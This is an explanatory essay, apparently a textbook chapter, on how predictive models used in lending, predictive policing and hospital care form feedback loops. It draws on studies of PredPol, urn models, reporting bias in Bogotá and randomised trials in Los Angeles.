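# Predictive models as feedback controllers in decisions about people

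## How a prediction becomes part of a control loop

A predictive model is a formula fitted to past records. It takes what an organisation knows about a person and returns an estimate of something the organisation does not know yet. Lenders use such models to estimate who will fail to repay, hospitals to spot patients who may have sepsis, and schools to find pupils likely to drop out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools for decisions about defendants awaiting trial.

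When a bank acts on a forecast about a loan applicant, its action changes both what happens to the applicant and what the bank later records. Standard methods for building predictive models assume that the forecast has no such effect, which is reasonable for tomorrow's rain but not for a loan. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use "performativity" to mean a prediction's causal influence on what it predicts. When the bank fits its next model to the new records, those records already include the old model's effects. The result is a feedback loop, in which a model's predictions affect its later data or outcomes through the decisions based on them.

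### One loan, from application to retraining

Suppose a delivery driver asks a bank for $5,000 over three years to repair her van. The bank knows her income, debts and credit score, and it has a model trained on the records of earlier borrowers. The model's target, the quantity it is trained to predict, is whether a borrower defaults within the three years. The model estimates her chance of default at 8%.

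To act on that number, the bank needs a decision rule, which is a rule or habit that turns a prediction into an action. This bank lends at 9% interest if predicted default is below 5%, lends at 18% if it is between 5% and 10%, and refuses above 10%. So the driver gets her loan at 18%. Three years later the bank records the observed outcome, which is whatever happened under the decision it took. Once a year it retrains the model by adding the finished loans to its files and fitting the model again.

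*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the general form of a prediction-based decision. The target Y is unknown when the decision must be made, so a model predicts it from the person's recorded features. The simplest decision rule is to act whenever the prediction Ŷ exceeds a threshold τ.

The target is often a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. If the bank wants to know whether its customers can afford their loans, default is a rough proxy, because a driver who keeps up her instalments by falling behind on the rent counts as a success. Baumann cites a better-known case from American health care, where an algorithm meant to find patients with high medical needs used their past health costs instead, and Black patients received less support as a result.

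### The parts of the loop

Control engineers design feedback on purpose, and their vocabulary fits the bank example quite well. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a control textbook, defines feedback as two or more changing systems connected so that each influences the other. The systems form a closed loop when they are connected in a cycle, and an open loop when that cycle is broken. A model that a bank fits once, tests on old files and never uses is open-loop in this sense.

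The usual first example of feedback control is a house with a thermostat. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a sample chapter from an engineering textbook, describes one on a day when it is 50°F outside. At six in the morning, the setting rises from 55°F to 65°F. The furnace runs until the room is slightly above 65°F, switches off, and comes on again when the temperature falls slightly below 65°F. All but one of the parts of this system have a counterpart in the bank.

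| Part of the loop | Heated house | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| System acted on | The house and the air in it | The people who might borrow, and their finances |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Application forms, credit files, repayment records |
| Estimator | None needed; the reading serves | The predictive model |
| Controller | The thermostat's switching logic | The model together with the decision rule |
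| Actuator | Furnace | The loan at its price, or the refusal |
| Set point | The temperature on the dial | Usually none |
| Disturbance | Cold weather, an open door | A recession, an illness, a lost job |

A predictive model is only an estimator, which turns sensor readings into a figure for something the sensors do not measure directly. The controller is the part that picks the action, so in the bank it has to include the decision rule. A second bank could buy the same model, refuse everyone it scores above 7%, and turn the driver away. That bank would then have no repayment record for her and would gather a different set of files from the same town. The two banks would be running different loops with the same estimator, and testing the model's accuracy on old data could not reveal the difference.

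People are often part of the controller too. If a loan officer can overrule the model, the officer's habits are part of the decision rule. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control as a continuous cycle of sensing, decision-making and intervention, in which the decision-maker need not be one individual or one piece of technology. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) had already argued in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* that machine learning systems in feedback with society are better described as performing feedback control than as making predictions from a fixed dataset.

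A control loop can fail even when its sensor is accurate, because the sensor may measure the wrong thing. Pearson's chapter describes a thermostat set to 68°F in a living room with a fire burning, while someone working in the study is freezing. The thermometer is accurate and the furnace responds to it correctly, but the reading comes from the wrong room. A proxy can fail in the same way, by accurately measuring something other than what matters to the decision.

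### A loop without a set point

A householder who sets the thermostat to 65 has chosen a target for the house, and anyone can check whether the furnace reached it. The bank has set no such target for its borrowers. Its model is trained to match recorded defaults as closely as possible, and its rule has a 10% cut-off, but the bank compares that cut-off with one applicant's prediction at a time, never with the condition of the population. The loop changes how many people in the town have credit, and at what price, even though nobody has specified what either should be.

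The bank does have a goal, which is profit. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a simulated lender as the interest earned on loans that people repay, minus the principal lost on loans they do not. A lender can optimise this objective, but it ranks results by their value to the bank, and what happens to borrowers is only a by-product.

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) use a small simulation to show that a feedback loop can settle into a state that no designer specified. Their simulated platform has 1,000 users and recommends a video to anyone whose predicted interest exceeds one half. Users fall into two groups of 496 and 504, and the larger group is less interested in the video on average. People who get no recommendation leave, and each newcomer is more likely to come from whichever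 group is larger at the time. After 10,000 steps, the group of 504 has shrunk to 89, and it stays at that size, even though the model never uses group membership as an input. Pagan and colleagues call this imbalance "simply a property of the closed-loop dynamics". Because they built the majority's pull on newcomers into the simulation, the size of the drop is not evidence about real platforms.

An institution can sometimes supply the missing set point, but it is not easy. *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis, studies optimal control, the mathematics of choosing actions that best serve a stated objective, for physical systems. It sets that framework aside for decisions about people because measurement is difficult, predictability is limited and human values do not translate into one definite mathematical objective.

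A control loop can also take its target from past behaviour. Pearson's chapter mentions newer thermostats that infer the wanted temperature from patterns in the household's behaviour, which is reasonable if the household was choosing its temperature all along. A lender that uses past defaults as its only guide does something similar, but with much weaker justification, because nobody chose the past pattern of defaults as a good one. The lender's loop then leaves out the desired outcome, which is the result the decision-maker wants to bring about, whether or not it has been common so far.

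### Amplifying and damping

Amplifying feedback enlarges an initial difference or error. For example, when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the amplifier boosts that sound again and the system squeals. Damping feedback shrinks the difference or error. In Pearson's cruise-control example, a 1% slope slows a car by 5 mph if the throttle is fixed, but by only about 0.05 mph if the controller reacts to the speedometer.

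Engineers call amplifying loops positive feedback and damping loops negative feedback, terms that mislead people outside engineering. Pagan and colleagues found the word "negative" applied to a loop that had bad social effects but was positive in the engineering sense. They add that a loop's sign does not determine whether it is stable. An amplifying loop may stop growing because it reaches a limit, such as a bank refusing every applicant, and a damping loop can overshoot and oscillate.

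Feedback loops in lending can be amplifying or damping. A loop amplifies if costlier loans cause more defaults and those defaults raise the next model's predictions. In *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) simulated a case that looks damping. They generated 1,000 households at a time, with incomes drawn from US census tables for 2002 to 2020, and set each mortgage at three and a half times the household's income. Every household got a mortgage for the first two years. After that, a scorecard refitted every year decided who got one, based on past defaults and whether income exceeded $15,000. Over five runs, the average default rates of Black, white and Asian households drifted down towards a similar level. But only households with mortgages can default, so groups can converge on the same default rate while their chances of being offered a mortgage stay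 far apart.

### Where a decision re-enters the system

"Feedback" covers several different mechanisms, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another. Pagan and colleagues drew the decision process as a block diagram, from a person's arrival to the final decision, and, after checking it against 24 papers, identified five points where the decision could feed back into the process. Their lending cases are reasoned examples, not measurements, but we can use them to follow the driver's loan, or its refusal, through each point.

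**Who applies.** A refusal can affect people who have never dealt with the bank. If the driver's colleagues hear that the bank turns drivers down, some will not apply, and the bank will know even less about drivers next year. Pagan and colleagues call this a sampling feedback loop. Palit and colleagues built it into their lending simulator, where each group's application rate depends on the approvals it has seen so far. When they trained the lender to approve creditworthy applicants at equal rates in both groups, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When they trained it to equalise the groups' wealth, nearly everyone got a loan at some point.

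A higher interest rate can also change who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) models a market in which safer borrowers are more sensitive to cost. When the rate rises, they tend to leave, so the remaining pool is riskier, and the next model is fitted to that pool. The average default rate goes up although no individual has become a worse risk. The sensitivity of safer borrowers is an assumption of the model, and a lender would have to check it against its own applicants.

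A lending decision can change the person's real circumstances. Without the loan the van stays broken, the driver loses work, and by next year she may be less able to repay than when the bank first assessed her. A loan at a higher rate weakens her finances more slowly. At 9% interest she would pay about $159 a month; at 18% she pays about $181, or roughly $780 more over the three years. Pagan and colleagues call this an individual feedback loop, in which the decision changes what the features were supposed to measure. The simulator of Palit and colleagues includes a mild version, in which a repaid loan adds to a borrower's wealth while a refusal or a default leaves it unchanged. Refused people therefore fall behind those who borrow and repay, but they don't become poorer. Real defaults usually leave the borrower worse off.

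**The recorded features.** A credit score can move while the person behind it stays the same. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) adapts a lending model that Lydia Liu and four co-authors published in 2018, in which repayment raises the score, default lowers it and refusal leaves it where it was. If repayment adds G points, default removes L points, and the chance of repayment is p, then a loan changes the expected score by

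pG − (1 − p)L.

Suppose G = 20 and L = 80, which are again invented figures. The driver, with a 92% chance of repaying, can expect to gain 12 points. For anyone whose chance is below 80%, the expected change is negative, so on average an approval hurts their record more than a refusal would. But a refused applicant also loses the chance to improve their record by repaying.

In practice, this feature feedback loop is hard to separate from a change in a person's real circumstances. The 2026 model, for example, draws a person's next repayment from the updated score, so it doesn't distinguish the score from the person's circumstances. Pagan and colleagues criticize much of the literature for blurring the two. The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies, since correcting a file helps a driver with a misleading score but not one with a broken van.

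A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. The extra $22 a month, for example, gives the driver a reason to miss a payment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) opens with this case, in which a high predicted risk leads to a high interest rate that helps cause the default. Such a prediction is self-fulfilling, meaning that its use makes the predicted outcome more likely. (A self-defeating prediction makes the outcome less likely, as when a forecast of light traffic draws drivers onto a road.) Suppose the driver's chance of default would have been 6% at the lower rate and is 8% at the higher one. The bank's records will match its 8% prediction and won't show the 6%. Refusing the loan cannot influence default in this way, because without a loan there is nothing to default on. Pagan and colleagues also stress that an altered outcome closes the loop only if the bank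 uses it again, for instance in retraining.

**The training data.** If the bank had refused the driver a loan, it would never have learned whether she would have repaid. Data are selective when they exist only for the people or places that earlier decisions picked out. Police records of crime have the same gap wherever officers do not patrol. Pagan and colleagues call this an ML (machine learning) model feedback loop, because the decision determines which cases the next model is fitted to. The more expensive loan does leave a record, but only of how the driver coped at 18%. If the bank could record every applicant's outcome regardless of its decision, this path would disappear, but the other four could remain.

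**Strategic responses.** People who know the rule can act on it, by changing either their real circumstances or only the recorded features. Pagan and colleagues treat this as a special form of feedback, which they call adversarial. That word seems odd for a refused driver who pays off an old debt before trying again, since she has become a better risk. A driver who opens several credit lines because they raise her score has changed little beyond her file. Similarly, in an old story retold in Pearson's chapter, a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees lowered only the reading, by holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

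One lending decision can set off all of these feedback loops at once, and their effects can oppose each other. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, the platform at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Feedback nearly eliminated this error as new clicks updated the recorded features.

### What does not count as feedback

Bias in a model does not prove that there is a feedback loop. If a bank's managers turned down applicants from certain streets for decades, a model fitted to their files can repeat that pattern on its first day, before it has influenced anyone. Dobbe and colleagues separate this pre-existing bias from emergent bias, which arises only in use. The distinction depends on how far back one looks. Unfair decisions in earlier rounds can leave people poorer, and data that accurately describe their poverty then contain what Pagan and colleagues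 call historical bias. The effects of an old loop can therefore look like ordinary facts in current data.

Not every shift in the data comes from the model. Loan defaults rise in a recession whatever the bank's model predicts. Fybish and Susnjak call such shifts external, or exogenous, and distinguish them from shifts caused by deploying the model. A useful test is whether the change would have happened if the bank had not used its model, but this is hard to determine in practice. Liu and colleagues, for example, cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, but warn that the effects of such tools are difficult to separate from those of wider reforms among prosecutors.

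Finally, a prediction can create a feedback loop only if someone acts on it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that gave a random selection of caseworkers a tool recommending the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool, so even accurate recommendations could hardly affect the jobseekers or their later records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the underlying distinction to the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who in 1954 distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can change the course of events. A bank's risk score is seldom public in the ordinary sense, but it still has causal power because the bank uses it to set prices.

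### Morgenstern, Merton and Goodhart

The idea is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell it, he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome it predicted, an effect now called performativity. Herbert Simon, among others, answered in the 1950s that a published forecast can still come true. Morgenstern saw performativity as a reason to give up on forecasting, but *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) treats it as the purpose of prediction, since people predict poverty in order to alleviate it.

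The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, using a run on a solvent bank as his example. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes his definition, which begins with "a false definition of the situation" and ends with the new behaviour that makes it come true. The driver's loan fits this definition imperfectly, because Merton's depositors start from a belief that checking the bank's books would have refuted. The prediction of 8% is correct at the price the bank charges, so an auditor who compares predictions with repayments will never find it false.

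In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once an authority relies on it for control. His point concerns the evidence that goes into a forecast, whereas Morgenstern and Merton were concerned with the event the forecast describes. For example, having several open credit lines may have been a fair sign of a reliable borrower while people opened them for their own reasons. Once the bank's cut-off rewards open credit lines, applicants open them to qualify, and they become a much weaker sign that a borrower will repay.

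## Data collected only where the model directs attention

Under Goodhart's law, applicants weaken a bank's evidence by responding to its lending rule. Selective data can mislead an organisation even when nobody responds to its rule. A bank has repayment records only for the borrowers it accepted, an employer sees job performance only among the people it hired, and a parole board learns about reoffending only among the prisoners it released.

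Selective data collection is harder to notice in policing than in lending. A refused loan leaves an application with no repayment outcome, so an analyst can count the missing outcomes. A drug deal on a street with no officer leaves no record at all, so a model fitted to the street's crime totals treats the deal as if it had not happened.

Much of the research concerns PredPol, a commercial program that dozens of American police forces have used to plan patrols. It divides a city into squares 500 feet wide and estimates the risk of crime in each one for the coming shift. Officers get a map of the highest-scoring squares and visit them between calls. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula, which borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks:

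λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over the past crimes recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each crime initially raises the estimate by θω, and the effect fades at a rate set by ω. Because the formula uses only recorded crimes, the program predicts where crimes will be recorded, which may differ from where they will happen.

### One officer and two areas

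Ensign and colleagues used an urn model, a standard device in probability theory, to isolate the effect of selective data. In the model, one officer patrols a precinct with two areas, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. Otherwise she leaves the urn unchanged.

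The balls represent the model's training data, and their proportions set the odds of where the next patrol goes. The officer is unprejudiced and finds crime at the area's true rate on any visit, so any error comes from where she went. Ensign and colleagues also give the loop a set point, which the bank's loop lacked. An area's share of the patrols should equal its share of the precinct's crime.

Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate, so each should get half the patrols. In the long run A's share does settle down, but the value it settles on is a random draw from a Beta distribution. The density of that distribution at share x is proportional to

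x^(r−1) (1 − x)^(k−1),

where r and k are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. The crime rate appears nowhere in this expression. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and luck in the first few discoveries largely decides the outcome. If it starts with 600 red and 400 black, the long-run share will almost certainly lie within five points of 60%.

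A precinct that inherits lopsided records keeps lopsided patrols, no matter how much time passes. An area with 60% of the patrols supplies about 60% of the discoveries, which then justify sending it 60% of the patrols. On average, this loop preserves the initial difference. An auditor who compared the predictions with the new records would find nothing wrong. If officers chose areas by tossing a coin instead, their records would converge on the true distribution of crime between the areas.

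### A difference of one percentage point

Suppose she finds crime on 10% of her visits to A and 11% of her visits to B. The right split would send 52.4% of patrols to B, but in the urn model B eventually gets all of them with probability 1.

When patrols are evenly split, B yields 11 discoveries for every 10 in A, or 52.4% of the new records. That share would be right if the loop stopped there, but the next patrols follow the records, so B now has more visits as well as more crime per visit. Whatever the split, the odds that a new record comes from B are 1.1 times the odds that a patrol goes there. B produces 76.7% of new records when it gets 75% of patrols, and 90.8% when it gets 90%. Its share of new records always exceeds its share of patrols, until no patrols go to A.

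The theorem gives the eventual outcome of this amplifying feedback, but not how long it takes. Each new ball changes the urn's proportions less as the urn fills up. From an even split, and ignoring chance, B's count has to grow about fourteenfold before B receives 56% of the patrols, and about 31 billion-fold before it receives 90%. A precinct with rates this close would never reach the runaway in practice. The runaway comes much sooner when the rates are further apart, or when the model discards old records.

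If a police force wanted only to find as many crimes as possible per patrol, and crime rates never changed, sending every patrol to B would be the best policy. The records would still be misleading about A, and if crime there did double, no officer would be there to detect the increase.

### Oakland, with and without residents' reports

Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and compared its choices with a synthetic population of likely drug users, built from public health data. The simulated patrols kept returning to the same neighbourhoods, largely poor and minority ones, and drifted far from the estimated pattern of drug use. Lum summarises the study in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a post for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

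Ensign and colleagues put three areas from these data into their urn. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, the second had 379 and a randomly chosen third had 7. Their estimated numbers of drug incidents per day were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. The first area had 87 times as many records as the third, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. They ran the urn 1,000 times for 1,000 days, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. If patrols were split between the first two areas in proportion to the estimated rates, the first would get 56.7% of them, but the urn converged to sending it 100%.

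Real police forces also receive emergency calls from both areas every day, wherever the officer is, so the neglected area keeps adding records and its share cannot fall to zero. But the records are still skewed towards the area she visits, because they include her discoveries there as well as residents' calls.

The model puts a number on what remains. Let q be the true share of crime in the area with less of it. Let κ be the total weight of residents' reports divided by the weighted gap between the two discovery rates. That area's long-run share of patrols is then

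(1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − κq ).

In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, giving reports and discoveries equal weight makes κ equal to 21. Area B then ends up with 53.6% of the patrols, when the correct share is 52.4%. The last column of the table shows the results of the same formula for Oakland.

| Areas compared | Records at the start | Share of patrols the first area should get | Share it gets from discoveries alone | Share it gets when reports have equal weight |
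|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 609 and 379 | 56.7% | 100% | about 60% |
| First and random third | 609 and 7 | 61.0% | 100% | about 66% |

Reports remove most of the error in these cases but, as Ensign and colleagues stress, not all of it. The formula also rests on two favorable assumptions: that residents report crime at its true rate and that patrols don't affect their willingness to call. When Ensign and colleagues replaced the urn with PredPol's own algorithm and ran it for a simulated year, patrol shares varied widely from one run to the next, even when many incidents were reported.

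### Discarding records on purpose

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose filters the data going into the prediction program without changing the program itself. When the officer finds a crime, she draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball is the other colour. She therefore discards a larger share of the discoveries from areas that patrols visit more often.

Suppose an officer makes one patrol a day, 90% of them in A, and both areas have a crime rate of 10%. Over 100 days she finds, on average, nine crimes in A and one in B. She keeps each record from A with probability 10% and each record from B with probability 90%, so each area adds an average of 0.9 records. In general, if a is A's share of patrols and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, records from A enter the urn at the rate a × λ_A × (1 − a) and records from B at the rate (1 − a) × λ_B × a. Both rates contain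 the factor a(1 − a), so new records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates. With this filter, the Oakland urns settled at the right shares, and PredPol's output fluctuated around them with considerable noise.

The example discards more than four-fifths of the records. A less wasteful version keeps them all and divides the count in each place by the probability that a patrol would have gone there, so the nine crimes in A count as 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 and the single crime in B as 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. Survey statisticians have done this since 1952, when Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the method for samples in which some people are more likely to be picked than others.

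Both versions work only if every area has some chance of a visit. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) describes a large American jurisdiction where PredPol marks the 24 highest-scoring squares in each district every shift. This hard cut-off gives all other squares no chance of a directed patrol, and weighting cannot replace records that were never made because no officer was there. Police would have to send out some patrols at random.

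The correction also rests on what Ensign and colleagues call "truth in crime data", the assumption that discoveries and reports both track real crime. If two areas have equal crime but officers are twice as likely to search people in A, the corrected urn will eventually assign two-thirds of patrols to A, because the correction accounts for where officers are sent but not for how readily they search people there.

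### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Residents' reports also violate this assumption if victims in some places call the police less often. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested how much this matters, using a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people across 19 districts of Bogotá. The share of residents who had been victims of a crime in the previous half-year ranged from 5% to 18% across districts, and the share of those victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

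Differences of this size can reverse a ranking. In the district of Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims and 13% of victims reported, which gives about 2.3 reports per 100 residents. Usme had half the victimisation rate, 9%, but 33% of its victims reported, so it produced about 3 reports per 100.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime to match the survey and deleted the unreported incidents. They then fitted a model much like PredPol's and had it pick the 50 worst cells on a one-kilometre grid each day. Usaquén got 20.4% as many hot spots as it should have had, while Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126.1%. A cell in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it. A simple moving average produced similar errors, so the earthquake formula was not the cause.

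Patrols had no effect on anything in this simulation, so feedback did not cause the misallocation, and the urn correction would not remove it even if applied perfectly. A police force might try dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate. When Akpinar and colleagues did this, most districts got roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong cells, because a single multiplier for a whole district does not identify which streets have the unreported crimes. Correcting this fully would require a separate survey for each of several hundred small areas.

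A police force cannot safely guess which areas under-report crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim were reported more often than those with any other racial pairing, at 44% compared with 25–33%. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of similar areas to flag places where reporting looks unusual. This can help an auditor decide where to look, but it does not estimate how many crimes are missing from the records.

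People who read crime figures may ignore reporting rates even when the rates are available. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 182 captains of Colombia's national police, who routinely decide where patrols go. The captains saw the number of reports from two fictitious neighbourhoods, could look up each one's reporting rate, and earned money for correctly saying which had more crime. For example, if the first had 120 reports at a rate of 75% and the second had 100 at a rate of 50%, the second had more crime, with 200 crimes against 160. The captains were right 77% of the time when the raw counts pointed to the correct neighbourhood, and 41% of the time when they did not. More than a third never looked at the reporting rates, although they were free to view.

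In one version of the task, choosing an area raised its reporting rate in the next round, and 37% of the captains got stuck overpredicting crime in the same area. This feedback loop arose without a predictive model. González and colleagues also offered the captains an algorithm that already adjusted for reporting rates, but on average it did not help. Captains who ignored reporting rates overrode the algorithm whenever it contradicted the raw counts. A correction inside the model can therefore fail to change decisions if officers are free to override it.

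### Two objections, and a simulation of Baltimore

Akpinar and colleagues describe two objections that PredPol's defenders raised to the Oakland work. The company said it used only crimes that victims mostly report themselves, not drug offences or arrests. Defenders also objected that the simulations assumed sending officers to an area leads to more recorded crime there, whereas patrols are meant to prevent crime.

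The Bogotá results weaken the first objection, because reported crime is also biased. But the objection still matters for feedback. Burglary victims call the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby, so patrols influence burglary records much less than they influence drug records. Lum and Isaac had allowed for both sources of error in their article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, writing that police records measure "some complex interaction between criminality, policing strategy, and community–police relations".

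Unlike the earlier simulations, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol with hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever recent crimes cluster on a map. A city that gave up predictive policing would probably go back to this practice. The study used Baltimore's real crime records to simulate 300 days of PredPol and of two versions of hot-spot policing, one using a month of records and the other a year or more. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, and in half of the eight settings residents also reported 40% of crimes.

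Over the whole period, PredPol detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings. In five settings, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average police share. But its patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, while the same happened in six settings with the one-month hot-spot method and three with the longer one. By the last day, the longer hot-spot method was detecting the most crime in six settings. A city that tested PredPol for a few months might therefore choose it even though its advantage was already shrinking.

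The direction of the drift depended on which crimes PredPol was trained on. It shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when trained on aggravated assaults alone, but in most settings it shifted them towards White neighbourhoods when trained on all crimes. Amplifying feedback enlarges whatever imbalance the incoming records contain, regardless of which group is affected.

Semsar and colleagues assume that recorded crimes are all the crimes that occurred and that every neighbourhood has the same reporting rate, so their simulation cannot detect the kind of error found in Bogotá. It may also be measuring fairness against records that past policing had already skewed. The simulation leaves out deterrence, so it does not answer the second objection.

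### What happened to arrests in Los Angeles

Evidence from real deployments is scarcer. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reports a joint analysis with the news site Gizmodo of more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions sent to dozens of police agencies. The neighbourhoods the software targeted differed persistently in race and income from those it did not target. Real differences in crime, uneven reporting and feedback could each produce that pattern, and the locations of the predictions are not enough to distinguish between them.

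A randomised trial gives stronger evidence about cause and effect. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a daily map of 20 squares to patrol. Each day, either the algorithm or a police analyst, selected at random, chose the squares, and the officers did not know which. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler compared arrests on the two kinds of day and found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, and the paper declares this interest.

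On days when the algorithm directed patrols, total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly, but arrests inside the marked squares roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this increase to the algorithm being better at finding places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same under both methods in two divisions, and lower under the algorithm in the third (8.5% compared with 14.9%).

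The trial is good evidence that replacing an analyst with this algorithm did not noticeably change who was arrested from one day to the next, but it is much weaker evidence about feedback. The two methods alternated in the same divisions, and the crimes reported on both kinds of day went into the same records. If patrols were gradually distorting those records, the distortion would have affected both kinds of day, and a comparison between them would largely miss it. The trial also had no days without a map, so it could not reveal a bias common to the analyst and the algorithm. And the algorithm used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so the doubled arrests never went back into it. They would have in a system trained on arrests, and Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted there.

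### When patrols prevent the crime

Deterrence would produce damping feedback. A high prediction brings a patrol, the patrol prevents crime, fewer crimes are recorded, and the next prediction for that square is lower. Whether this outweighs the amplifying effect depends on how the type of crime gets recorded. The number of recorded crimes is the number of crimes multiplied by the chance that each one is recorded. If a patrol deters 30% of crimes, the recorded number rises only if that chance increases by more than 43%. A patrol hardly changes the chance for burglary, but could easily double or triple it for drug possession, which is seldom recorded unless an officer finds it.

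Jabri's study measures the combined effect. On 20 November 2019 the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used to make its patrol maps, which changed the squares shown to officers. PredPol kept calculating the old squares but sent them to no one. Jabri could therefore compare squares officers had been told to patrol with squares the same formula had picked but that had not been shown to officers, adjusting for each square's recent crime.

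Serious property and violent crime fell by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, from an average of 9.3, a drop of nearly a third. Crime did not appear to move to neighbouring squares, since the total for each square and its eight neighbours also fell. But calls about shots fired rose by slightly more than 0.5 per 1,000, from an average of just under 0.5, perhaps because people are more willing to call when police are close, or because the officers heard the shots themselves. Traffic incidents also seemed to rise, though that estimate is less certain.

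PredPol used both serious crimes and shots-fired calls as inputs to its predictions. The program therefore ran a damping loop through the serious crimes and an amplifying loop through the shots-fired calls. Removing shots-fired calls from the inputs would break the amplifying loop. Traffic incidents were not an input, and these results are a reason to keep them out.

The racial results are less reassuring than those from Los Angeles. In the patrolled squares, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, but arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion, and arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise. The two studies are compatible because the Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing squares, while Jabri compared squares on the officers' map with similar squares that were not on it. Patrols of this kind may widen racial gaps in arrests however the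 squares are chosen.

Jabri had no data on where patrol cars actually went, so her estimates describe the effect of putting a square on the map. They come from one jurisdiction, and deterrence may vary widely between places. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence of a fall in crime, and another in Pittsburgh, where serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Officers in Pittsburgh made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, so the patrols added almost nothing to arrest records.

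Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked people instead of places, and the feedback that should have lowered the predicted risk seems to have been missing. A 2013 pilot listed 426 people whom a model put at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence, so that police commanders could arrange preventive contact with them. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated the pilot in 2016 by comparing the people on the list with similar people who were not. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or a homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The evaluators suggested that some officers had used the list for leads. Those arrests may have been correct, and matching people on their records cannot rule out differences that the police knew about and the researchers did not. But if an arrest raises a person's next score, using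 the list for leads will produce data that appear to confirm its predictions.

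## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

Police records leave out crimes that nobody reported or discovered. Hospital records can be much more complete, since staff nearly always know which patients died, but they can still mislead. A doctor who acts on a prediction that a patient will die changes that patient's chance of dying, and the records show only what happened afterward.

Fybish and Susnjak use two hospital models to show that a prediction can make the predicted outcome less likely or more likely. One model predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. If staff give those patients extra support and fewer of them return, the prediction is self-defeating. The other model predicts death. If a high score leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient then dies, the prediction is self-fulfilling.

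Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions can each help or harm people. A high-risk warning is meant to prevent the outcome it predicts, so an employment office that scores jobseekers to prevent long-term unemployment should hope that its predictions of long-term unemployment turn out wrong. A self-fulfilling prediction can also help people. If a hospital gives a scarce treatment to the patients most likely to survive, they become even more likely to survive. A self-defeating prediction can do harm when a doctor relies on a low-risk score to send home someone who needed treatment.

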